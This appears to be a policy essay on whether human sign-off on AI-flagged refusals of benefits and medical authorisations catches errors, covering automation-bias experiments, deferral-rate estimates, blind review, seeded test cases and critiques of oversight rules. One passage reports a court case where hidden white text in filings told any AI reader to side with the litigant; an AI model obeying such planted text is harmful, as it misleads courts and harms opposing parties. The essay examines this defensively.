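The clinician is an employee or contractor of a company that profits from refusals. CMS adjusts the company's payments based on quality measures. The company also loses its payment for a refusal overturned on appeal, but how well this deters wrongful refusals depends on how many patients appeal.

Suppose a company earns a fee *f* from each refusal, and a share *a* of its wrongful refusals end in a successful appeal. If it loses only the fee in those cases, a wrongful refusal earns it on average:

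*f* × (1 − *a*)

When Cigna introduced PxDx for one type of test, it reportedly expected about 5% of patients to appeal. If WISeR companies faced the same rate and every appeal succeeded, they would keep 95% of the fees from wrongful refusals. To make these refusals unprofitable, CMS would have to take back the fee for each overturned refusal and add a penalty of (1 − *a*) / *a* times the fee, where *a* is the appeal rate. At a rate of 5%, the penalty would be 19 times the fee.

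The real rate may be much higher, because WISeR covers more expensive procedures and hospitals have staff who handle appeals. If half of all wrongful refusals were overturned, a penalty equal to the fee would be enough. CMS could also find wrongful refusals by checking cases itself, without waiting for appeals.

### What the rules make anyone measure

The European and American rules have become fairly demanding about who signs and what that person should consider. They require much less measurement of whether the signatures stop wrong decisions:

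| Rule | What the signer must do or have | What someone must record or measure |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and real influence, under guidelines and case law | No specific measure of the review |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | No specific measure of the review |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, and the means to stay aware of automation bias | Logs and monitoring of the system |
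| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate confirmation by two competent people | Who verified each match |
| California's SB 1120 | Clinical competence, and consideration of the individual patient's case | Periodic review of the tool's performance and outcomes |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Individual review and independent medical judgement | No error rate or minimum time |
| WISeR | Confirmation by a licensed clinician with relevant expertise | Refusals overturned on appeal, and measures of quality |

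None of these rules specifically requires an organisation to report its deferral rate or the share of wrongful flags that its reviewers catch. California's rule comes closest, since the required review of outcomes could reveal that doctors sign nearly everything. But an insurer could also meet that requirement by measuring how accurately the software applies the coverage criteria. The AI Act's log for biometric matches would show that two people confirmed a match even if neither had looked at the photographs.

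Lawmakers have reasons not to set a numerical standard for review. A minimum of two minutes per file would waste time on simple cases and give reviewers a reason to leave difficult ones open on the screen without reading them. A minimum rejection rate would be worse, because it would push officials to reject correct flags. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing the right answers, and finding those costs money.

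Those objections do not apply to an audit of a random sample. The inspector general of the US health department carried out such an audit of private Medicare insurers, which must also have a qualified professional review medical refusals. Physicians and coding experts examined the records for a sample of requests for advance approval that 15 of the largest insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. The inspector general reported in 2022 that 13% of these requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. Figures based only on appeals would have missed most of those patients.

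## Ways to keep the human check independent

To find out whether its officials would catch a wrongful flag, an agency has to organise their work so that they form their own view of a claim, then test whether they do. In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the purpose of the review.

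### Deciding before seeing the AI output

The agency's software can hide the AI output until the official has entered "pay" or "refuse". She may then change her answer, but the log keeps both. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends the same record for doctors, so that a hospital can count changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether an official who agrees with the system relied on it. Even with that answer, cases where she and the system agreed from the start give no evidence about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

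Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think first. They showed 199 people recruited online photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

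| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three versions did not differ significantly, so answering first may help no more than a short delay. Participants also found these versions more complex, and people who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

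The effect was smaller among professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who saw the AI output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own diagnosis first. Answering first did not take noticeably longer. But those who answered first later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

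For refusals, this stubbornness mostly helps claimants, because an official who sticks to "pay" blocks the refusal. Claimants are less protected when the official is unsure of her first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants gave an answer and then saw the AI's. When the two differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. So when an official switches from "pay" to "refuse", an agency could send the file to a colleague who has seen neither her first answer nor the AI's.

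Hiding the flag until officials enter a decision fails if they enter "pay" on every file just to reveal it, although the log would soon show this. It also fails if they receive only flagged files, because they then know every file is flagged. Mixing in one unflagged file for every flagged one would solve that problem but double the number of files they have to read.

Another option is to ask the official for facts instead of a verdict. The official records the claimant's income and household from the documents, and the software applies the eligibility rules. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 items where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers did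 not show this imbalance, but they scored 25 percentage points lower on the items the model got right.

### Blind review of a random sample

An agency that cannot review every file blind can still review some that way. After one official signs a refusal but before it takes effect, a second official decides the claim without seeing the flag or the first decision. The EDPS calls this a parallel form of the four-eyes principle and contrasts it with the sequential form, in which the second person reviews the first one's answer.

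The second official's answers can reveal that the first is deferring to the system, even before anyone establishes which flags were right. Suppose the second official checks one in twenty refusals and, like her colleagues, would uphold 80% of right flags and 10% of wrongful ones. She will disagree with at most 36% of the refusals if the first official assesses every file, but with about 68% if the first defers on nine files in ten. At that level of deferral, her sample would contain about 63 refusals a month, enough to make the difference hard to miss.

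Reviewing a sample of cases protects only the people whose cases are in it. EDPS adds that agencies usually review samples after decisions have taken effect, and recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The agency should exclude those extra cases from the disagreement rate, which would otherwise mostly reflect the difficult files. It should also mix the sampled files with ordinary claims to keep the review blind.

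### Access to the original file

Officials should read the file before any AI summary of it. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when the summaries were negative and came before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. Reviews are very different from benefit files, but officials might be influenced in the same way if they first read a summary that opens with the reasons for refusing a claim.

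Reviewers still need to read the file when the system explains its suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions in decisions about tutoring. Adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, while highlighting passages in the original material had no significant effect. A link to the relevant payslip therefore seems safer than a paragraph arguing for refusal, although a single experiment is weak evidence.

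Sometimes an official needs access to exactly what the model received, because even the original file may contain text she cannot see. Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and public-sector risk, describes a court case in which a litigant hid tiny white text in his filings that instructed any AI system reading them to agree with him (Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*). An official would not see such text on her screen.

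In the second case, AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers found 39 discrepancies by obtaining an independent transcript. They could not have found these by rereading the AI-generated text. A benefits official likewise needs permission and time to check outside sources, for example by calling an employer.

In the third, a lawyer said he had removed invented citations from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft went to the court. A co-signature should therefore apply to one specific version of both the file and the refusal letter, and lapse if anyone changes either.

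### Written reasons for approvals

In *Human review*, a section of its audit toolkit, the UK regulator ICO expects organisations to log every case where a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. Logging only overrides adds to the extra effort that already discourages officials from rejecting flags. The toolkit separately asks for a log of what reviewers considered when making final decisions, and an agency can keep this log for approvals too.

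Officials should justify a refusal by citing a fact and where it appears in the file, such as a payslip showing income above the limit, rather than writing "I agree with the assessment". They then have to open the file to write the reason, and an auditor can check what they wrote against the payslip.

Requiring written reasons has less experimental support than requiring officials to decide first, because none of the experiments described here tested written reasons separately. Officials can also get round the rule by pasting in the same sentence each time or letting a language model write the reasons. The agency can search for repeated wording and stop the software from suggesting reasons, but it still has to check a sample of the reasons against the files.

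### Time for each file

Reviewing the invented agency's 1,350 flagged files takes 450 hours at 20 minutes each, or 22.5 hours at one minute each. Suppose the one-minute reviewers defer to the system on nine files in ten, while the 20-minute reviewers assess every file. The short review then prevents about 85 wrongful refusals and the long one 855. The extra 427.5 hours protect 770 more people, at about 33 minutes of work per person, or €22 if an official's time costs €40 an hour.

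A manager who compares only the average work per prevented refusal could wrongly prefer the short review. It takes about 16 minutes of work for each wrongful refusal it prevents, compared with about 32 for the long review, but it leaves 865 people wrongly refused. The stricter threshold is a better way to save time, since reviewing its 585 flags at 20 minutes each takes 195 hours.

Improving human review can help as much as improving the AI model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payment errors in the main US food-benefit programme, including a scenario in which officials reviewed only the cases flagged by AI. In that scenario, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if officials corrected 60% of the real errors in the flagged cases, and 21 reached it if officials corrected all of them. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% produced the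 same improvement. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but an agency choosing between a new model and more reviewers could run the same comparison on its own figures.

Time pressure also appeared to make people rely more on AI recommendations in their final judgements in the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Airports limit how long staff look at X-ray images, and EU rules set the maximum at 20 minutes, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Reading a benefit file takes longer, so an agency would have to find its own limit.

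The ICO expects a "manageable caseload" but gives no number. An official who reads files for five hours a day can assess 15 at 20 minutes each, so 1,350 flags need between four and five officials in a month of 20 working days. The limit should still apply when claims surge. If there are more flags than officials can assess, the agency should drop the lowest-scoring ones and pay those claims instead of asking officials to read faster.

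### Protection for officials who reject flags

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too much work and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices rather than their accuracy.

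An agency can reduce this pressure by setting no targets for refusals or savings and by not counting rejected flags in reviewers' appraisals. A supervisor who wants to reverse a reviewer's rejection of a flag should have to assess the file and sign the refusal herself, with her own reasons. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and their reporting lines to reflect this, which suggests that they should not report to the manager responsible for savings.

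The evidence for these measures comes from histories of failed schemes, so it is unclear how many wrongful refusals they would prevent. Formal protection may mean little to an official whose temporary contract is about to expire, and the EDPS lists stable contracts among the conditions for good oversight. Too much protection could let an official reject flags only for claimants who remind her of herself, so auditors should examine some rejected flags too.

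### Seeded cases

Airports have long tested their staff with seeded cases. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something and immediately learns whether the item was a test. Real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise never see one, and people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

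Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners' results predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

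Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. That requires about 170 cases by the standard formula they use. If 3% of the invented agency's flagged files were seeded, each official would see about nine seeded files a month and need around 19 months to reach 170, assuming that the results for baggage screening also apply to benefit files. The agency can therefore use seeded cases to assess a whole team fairly quickly, but it should be slow to use them against one official.

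Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images, and estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a benefits agency, a test file might stand out because the claimant has no earlier letters on file. Officials who notice this could examine the test files carefully and still approve real ones without reading them.

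Officials may also notice an error and still sign. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them when asked whether they agreed with the AI, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%). The agency should therefore count what officials sign, even when they express doubts.

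Airports test screeners by planting threats, but a benefits agency mainly needs to plant eligible claims that have been wrongly flagged. An American test plan by Maguire and Dunn covers a closer parallel, in which a baggage scanner also raises alarms on innocent bags and screeners have to tell false alarms from real threats. The agency should also plant some correct flags, because otherwise an official who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

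The shadow run is a good source of seeded cases because adjudicators have already established which of its flags were wrong. The agency can copy those files, change every identifying detail, and give them to officials who did not decide the originals. The copies need a hidden marker that makes the payment and letter systems ignore them and keeps them out of the statistics and any later training data. Officials may try to phone the employer in a seeded file, so the evaluation team has to provide a phone number and answer the calls.

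The agency should never plant a false flag in a real claimant's file. Airports can test screeners by adding fake items to images of real bags because the screener examines the image again without the fake item before the passenger gets the bag back. A benefits official tested this way would have to decide the claim twice while the claimant waited, and the false flag might still influence the second decision.

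### Estimating the deferral rate

Shadow mode provides a baseline for judging the results, because officials decide without seeing any flags. In the invented agency, adjudicators found 950 wrongful flags in the log. Officials had paid 855 of the wrongly flagged claims and refused 95, so their decisions contradicted 90% of the wrongful flags.

Call this blind rejection rate *b*, and let *s* be the share of wrongful flags they reject once they can see the output. An official who defers on a share *d* of files can reject wrongful flags only among the rest:

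*s* = (1 − *d*) × *b*, so *d* = 1 − *s* / *b*

If officials reject 90% of wrongful flags when they can't see the system's output, but only 9% when they can, the deferral rate is 1 − 0.09 / 0.90, or 90%.

The approval rate cannot show how often officials defer to the system, because it also depends on how many flags are right. Officials who approve 65% of flags might be deferring on half of their files if 30% of flags are right, or on none if 79% are. EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers trusted a good system or had stopped thinking about its ratings.

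The meal experiment allows a rough estimate of the deferral rate, because Buçinca and colleagues also tested people without AI on the same questions. If correct answers count as rejections of the AI's suggestion, the deferral rate was 1 − 8/49, or 84%, when participants saw the suggestion at once, and 45% when they had to think first. For the mammography experiment, the estimate has to use the radiologists' accuracy after correct suggestions in place of their accuracy in blind readings. On that basis, the figures in *Augmentation or erosion?* give deferral rates of 75% for inexperienced readers and 45% for very experienced ones, both probably too high.

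The formula cannot distinguish an official who never opened the file from one who read it and was persuaded by the flag. It can also overestimate deferral, because officials see mostly eligible claims in shadow mode but receive flagged ones in live use, where they have good reason to be more suspicious. The agency can check for this by having officials judge some current files blind. If the seeded cases are easier than real wrongful flags, the formula will instead underestimate deferral.

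Small samples are enough to detect heavy deferral but not light deferral. With 100 wrongful flags in each condition, an estimated deferral rate of 90% could plausibly mean a true rate anywhere from 81% to 95%. If officials rejected 90 flags without seeing the AI's output and 81 with it shown, the estimate would be 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

### Conditions for moving forward and going back

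The two regulators ask for much of the evidence needed for a decision to go live. The ICO wants a written test plan setting the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable margin of error, with the results going to senior management. Its optional suggestions include returning to manual decisions and "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The EDPS calls for regular outside audits of how far reviewers depend on the system's output and when they see it. It also wants standard measures of oversight, but these do not exist yet, so an agency has to choose its own numbers.

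The invented agency might set the following conditions before it starts, using the stricter threshold:

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| From shadow mode to pilot | The system flags at most 4% of eligible claimants, and at most 5% in any group. At least 45% of flags are right. Officials working blind reject at least 85% of the wrongful flags. The agency has funded 195 hours of review a month. |
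| From pilot to live use, after six months | The agency refuses a smaller share of eligible claimants with the system than without it. Officials reject at least 96 of 120 seeded wrongful flags and uphold at least 42 of 60 seeded correct ones. No payment has stopped before a co-signature. |
| Back to pilot | Officials reject fewer than 43 of the last 60 seeded wrongful flags, or the typical review takes less than ten minutes. |
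| Back to shadow mode | The model, the threshold or the eligibility rules change, or an audit finds that the system flags more than 5% of eligible claimants in any group. |
| Stop at once | A refusal takes effect without a valid co-signature, or a seeded case leads to a real letter or payment. |

The figure of 96 comes from a maximum deferral rate of 20%. If officials reject 90% of wrongful flags when they review blind, they would reject 72% when they defer on 20% of files. They need to reject 80% of the seeded wrongful flags, or 96 of 120, before the agency can be reasonably sure that their true rate is above 72%. At 20% deferral, the agency would wrongly refuse about 80 people, compared with 200 when officials worked alone. It would not do worse than before until deferral passed about 67%, but by then it would have lost most of the protection that the human check provides. Reviewing the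 180 seeded cases would take 60 hours.

Someone outside the project should monitor the triggers, and when one is met, the system should stop unless that person gives written reasons for continuing. The agency can return to fully human decisions only if it still has enough officials who can decide claims without the system. The blind reviews help those officials stay in practice.

A trigger also casts doubt on refusals that officials have already signed. The agency should re-examine every refusal signed since those officials last passed a check, and resume the claimants' payments during the review.

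## Does a required signature protect people or only assign blame?

An agency that meets the conditions above knows how many wrongful flags its officials catch, but most rules require only a signature. Critics argue that this requirement is itself harmful because it makes a bad system look safe and gives the agency someone to blame. Defenders reply that catching errors is only one reason to want a person to decide.

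### The case against relying on the signature

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, some stress the official's freedom to overrule the system, and some demand "meaningful" human input. His argument against relying on any of them has three steps:

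1. People cannot reliably do the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. The requirement therefore legitimises flawed systems, and moves responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.
3. So an agency should have to justify the system, and show that the oversight works, before using it.

Green begins with evidence of automation bias and of people overruling algorithms for the worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions often detained defendants who were recommended for release based on a risk score, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He also gives a general reason to expect human oversight to fail. Agencies adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

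That reason is weaker for benefit claims than for bail, because an official who has a payslip the model never saw can catch its mistake without being better at prediction. Dual control also prevents harmful overrides like the judges', since an official cannot impose a refusal on her own. Green's evidence that people defer to models is therefore a stronger objection to the co-signature than his evidence of bad overrides. He accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat, and one of the promising methods he lists is having officials decide before they see the model's output. It seems fair to presume that oversight fails until someone shows that it works, but the claim that it cannot work is too strong.

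For the second step, Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

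The example shows a court using human discretion to justify a doubtful tool, but not that the court would have banned the tool if judges had no discretion. Green also does not compare governments that require oversight with governments that do not. Some agencies adopt bad systems without using human oversight to justify them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, which Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment benefits. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, accused those who did not answer of fraud, and began taking their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed.

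The gap between these figures is large enough to suggest that reviewers prevented many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may have been easier. But nearly half of the accusations that passed review were false. After a class action, Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. Green's standard would also have required the state to show that the review would work.

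The third step concerns who bears the risk while evidence is missing. In the invented agency, the system with careful review would cut wrongful refusals from 200 a month to 95, so in each month spent waiting for proof, 105 more people are wrongly refused their benefit. But if officials defer to the system on nine files in ten, it would cause about 665 more wrongful refusals a month than if it weren't used. If these are the only two possibilities, waiting is better whenever the chance of heavy deference exceeds about 14% (105 / 770). Given the experiments on automation bias, few people would put the chance lower than that. Someone who thinks a government must above all avoid creating new victims would demand proof at even lower odds, and no experiment could prove that person wrong.

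### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a *moral crumple zone* as a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which she had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by letting the blame fall on the operator.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about the clogged filters that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly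 on human error.

Green describes a similar case in policing, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

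Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, Therac-25 radiation machines gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that they had delivered nothing. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technician, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that the operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and she appears to have been able to prevent it. A benefits official is vulnerable to such blame because her co-signature is written proof that she could have refused.

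Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea and studied public blame, mostly in the United States, so her cases cannot show how common the pattern is. In the legal disputes over Uber's drivers and Cigna's refusals, the people affected took action against the company, not the employee who had approved the decision. The signer may face more risk from her own employer. A log of the signer's work could help her, since it records her signature but also shows that her manager gave her 80 files that day.

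### Why defenders want a person to decide

One argument is about *individual justice*, the idea that people deserve to be assessed on their own case, not on conclusions drawn from people who resemble them. Binns (2019) explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that every predictive model falls short of this, including models designed to treat similar individuals alike, because any two people with the same recorded features get the same output. A human reviewer may be able to consider facts the system does not use and weigh mitigating circumstances. Geddes (2022) makes a similar case about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, arguing that the law has drawn its authority from looking carefully at the individual, while predictive algorithms draw theirs from patterns in a population.

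*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) separates two reasons for wanting this kind of discretion. People may think that the judge has information the algorithm lacks, or that a human decision is morally better and more legitimate. The first is an empirical claim. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the estimate does not apply. If such cases were common, developers could add religion to the model's inputs, and the doctor's advantage would shrink.

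Even with more data, someone would still have to decide whether to make an exception to a rule for a particular person. Suppose a claimant misses a reporting deadline because her child is dying. The agency could record that fact, but someone would have to judge whether it excuses her. This argument supports a co-signature only where the law gives the official discretion. If the claimant's income is above a fixed limit, the official cannot lawfully pay her out of sympathy.

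A second argument is that somebody must answer for the decision. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. But Crootof and colleagues think the person in the loop can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An official with one minute per file does not meet these conditions, so the head of the agency, who set that limit, could answer for the refusal instead. A named person must therefore be answerable, but the official who signs is not always the right one.

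The third argument is that people are owed a hearing. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that bureaucracies owe people the chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what losing a benefit means. It adds, citing the US Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States*, that the person who hears the case must also decide it. Many people seem to share the underlying worry. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions, in which participants raised arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The experiments are evidence of how people feel about these decisions, but whether the decisions wrong them is a moral question.

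An ordinary co-signature provides no hearing, since the official reads a file and never speaks to the claimant. To satisfy this argument, the agency would have to let the official call each person she intends to refuse and change her mind if the answer convinces her, and it would have to continue payments in the meantime. In the invented agency, an official who assesses every flagged file would refuse 415 claims a month. At 20 minutes each, the calls would add about 138 hours to the 450 she already spends reading files.

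### A signer who never changes an outcome

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers put a person in the loop without saying what she is there to do. They list nine possible roles. An official who signs without reading can fill some of them:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Can she do it without reading the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, unusual circumstances and bias | No |
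| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | No, unless the fault is obvious |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Only in appearance |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | She can take the blame |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A little |
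| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Yes |
| Interface | Pass information between the system and the claimant | Partly |

The roles a signer can fill this way mostly serve the agency or its staff. But a signer can also read every file and give a reason for every refusal, yet never block one. If the signature is meant to correct errors, she seems to be wasting her time.

Whether an official who signs every refusal is rubber-stamping depends on how accurate the flags are. If they are all correct, she finds a fact in each file that justifies the refusal, and the claimant learns which fact it was. She is not rubber-stamping, because if a claimant's payslip had shown a lower income, for example, she would have had no reason to write down. If 950 of the 1,350 flags are wrong, most of those files contain no true reason to refuse, and an official who still signs them all must be inventing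 reasons. Crootof and colleagues call such explanations little more than "post hoc rationalization". Invented reasons may be worse than none if they persuade people not to appeal.

The duplicated wages from the earlier example are a harder case because the file itself is wrong. An honest official would write that the claimant earned €2,400, and the claimant would see at once that the real figure was €1,200. Stating the actual reason for a refusal can therefore protect someone even when the official could not have caught the error. An agency could measure how often this happens by giving specific reasons to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing the two groups' rates of successful appeal.

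Software could print the same sentence about the €2,400, in which case the official would add only that a person stands behind the refusal. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. But an agency could make its decisions seem just as legitimate by pretending that someone had read the file. The signature can make the refusal actually more legitimate only if the official was free to withhold it.

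### A person who makes good advice worse

A system can also be more accurate alone than with its human partner. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites an estimate from the 2017 version of Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study that following a model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. If judges see such a model's advice and overrule it badly, they lose part of that gain.

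Suppose a system acting alone would needlessly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants, and judges who use its advice needlessly jail 80. Requiring a human decision then means that 30 more people are needlessly jailed. Someone who thinks every defendant has a right to a human decision can accept this harm, but has to explain it to those 30 people, who also have dignity. Crootof and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, say that protecting dignity sometimes has to be balanced against other serious harms.

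Dual control avoids the worst of this conflict, because a judge could release someone the system would jail but not the reverse. Her mistakes would then be releasing people who go on to commit crimes, which harms the victims of those crimes rather than defendants.

An official who can only block wrongful flags can still be unfair. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 claimants, 50 in each of two groups. The official blocks 45 flags in the group she finds sympathetic and 25 in the other, so 5 people in the first group and 25 in the second wrongly lose their benefit. Removing her would make the groups equal again, but another 70 eligible people would lose theirs. She should stay if the only concern is how many people suffer, but if the government must never treat one group worse than another, her presence is a problem even though both groups gain from it. The agency should keep her and work to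 reduce the bias, for example by hiding names, but until it succeeds, the 25 claimants have a fair complaint.

### Appeals, institutional oversight, liability and doing without AI

An agency could drop the co-signature and let people appeal to a human reviewer. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already lost something, many of whom do not know how to appeal or cannot afford to. The loss depends on how many do. If one in five wrongly refused people appeals and nine in ten of those appeals succeed, the invented agency reverses 18% of its wrongful refusals:

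| | Wrongful refusals before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Officials without AI | 200 | 164 |
| AI, with officials who assess every flag | 95 | 78 |
| AI, with officials who defer on nine files in ten | 865 | 709 |
| AI alone | 950 | 779 |

On these figures, appeals alone do better than a co-signature alone only if officials defer on more than 80% of files. Appeals would match careful review only if nine in ten wrongly refused people appealed and won. They have one moral advantage over the ordinary co-signature, which is that they can give the claimant a hearing before someone with the power to decide. Appeals are better used in addition to review before a refusal than in place of it.

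Green proposes *institutional oversight*. Before adopting a system for high-stakes decisions, an agency would publish a report explaining why the decision suits an algorithm, how well the system works, and what evidence shows that people can oversee it. He suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring once the system is live. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and can refuse approval. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* similarly argues that someone needs the power to suspend a system.

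This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, its threshold and the number of reviewers. If the tests were realistic, it would also have stopped the invented agency from going live with officials who sign everything. But a council never sees the individual claimant's file, so it cannot replace someone who does. It may also approve a harsh system because the people it harms are unpopular. Green's second objection applies to his own remedy too. A council that receives twenty long reports a year may approve them as routinely as a tired official signs flags, and its approval would give a bad system more legitimacy than the official's signature could.

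The most direct way to address the moral crumple zone is to make the agency liable for every wrongful refusal, whoever signed it. An agency that has to pay compensation has a reason to give its officials enough time. Green would not excuse officials entirely, but would judge them by whether anyone could reasonably have done what the agency asked. However, US judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop, according to Crootof and colleagues. Agency liability also depends on someone discovering the wrongful refusal, so it has the same weakness as the WISeR fees if few people appeal, and compensation a year later does not undo an eviction.

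The remaining option is to make the decision without AI. Green would base this choice on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the system is trustworthy, the decision can rely mostly on the system, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the system helps them. An income-tested benefit needs little discretion, but a system whose flags are wrong seven times in ten is hard to call trustworthy, so the invented agency would have to produce those tests.

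Green thinks no test result should be enough to justify some uses of AI. He wants governments to ban police facial recognition outright, and many critics of the technology object to the surveillance more than to the errors. Shadow mode and dual control do not address this objection, because a system that never misidentified anyone, with two careful officers confirming every match, would still let the police follow people through a city.
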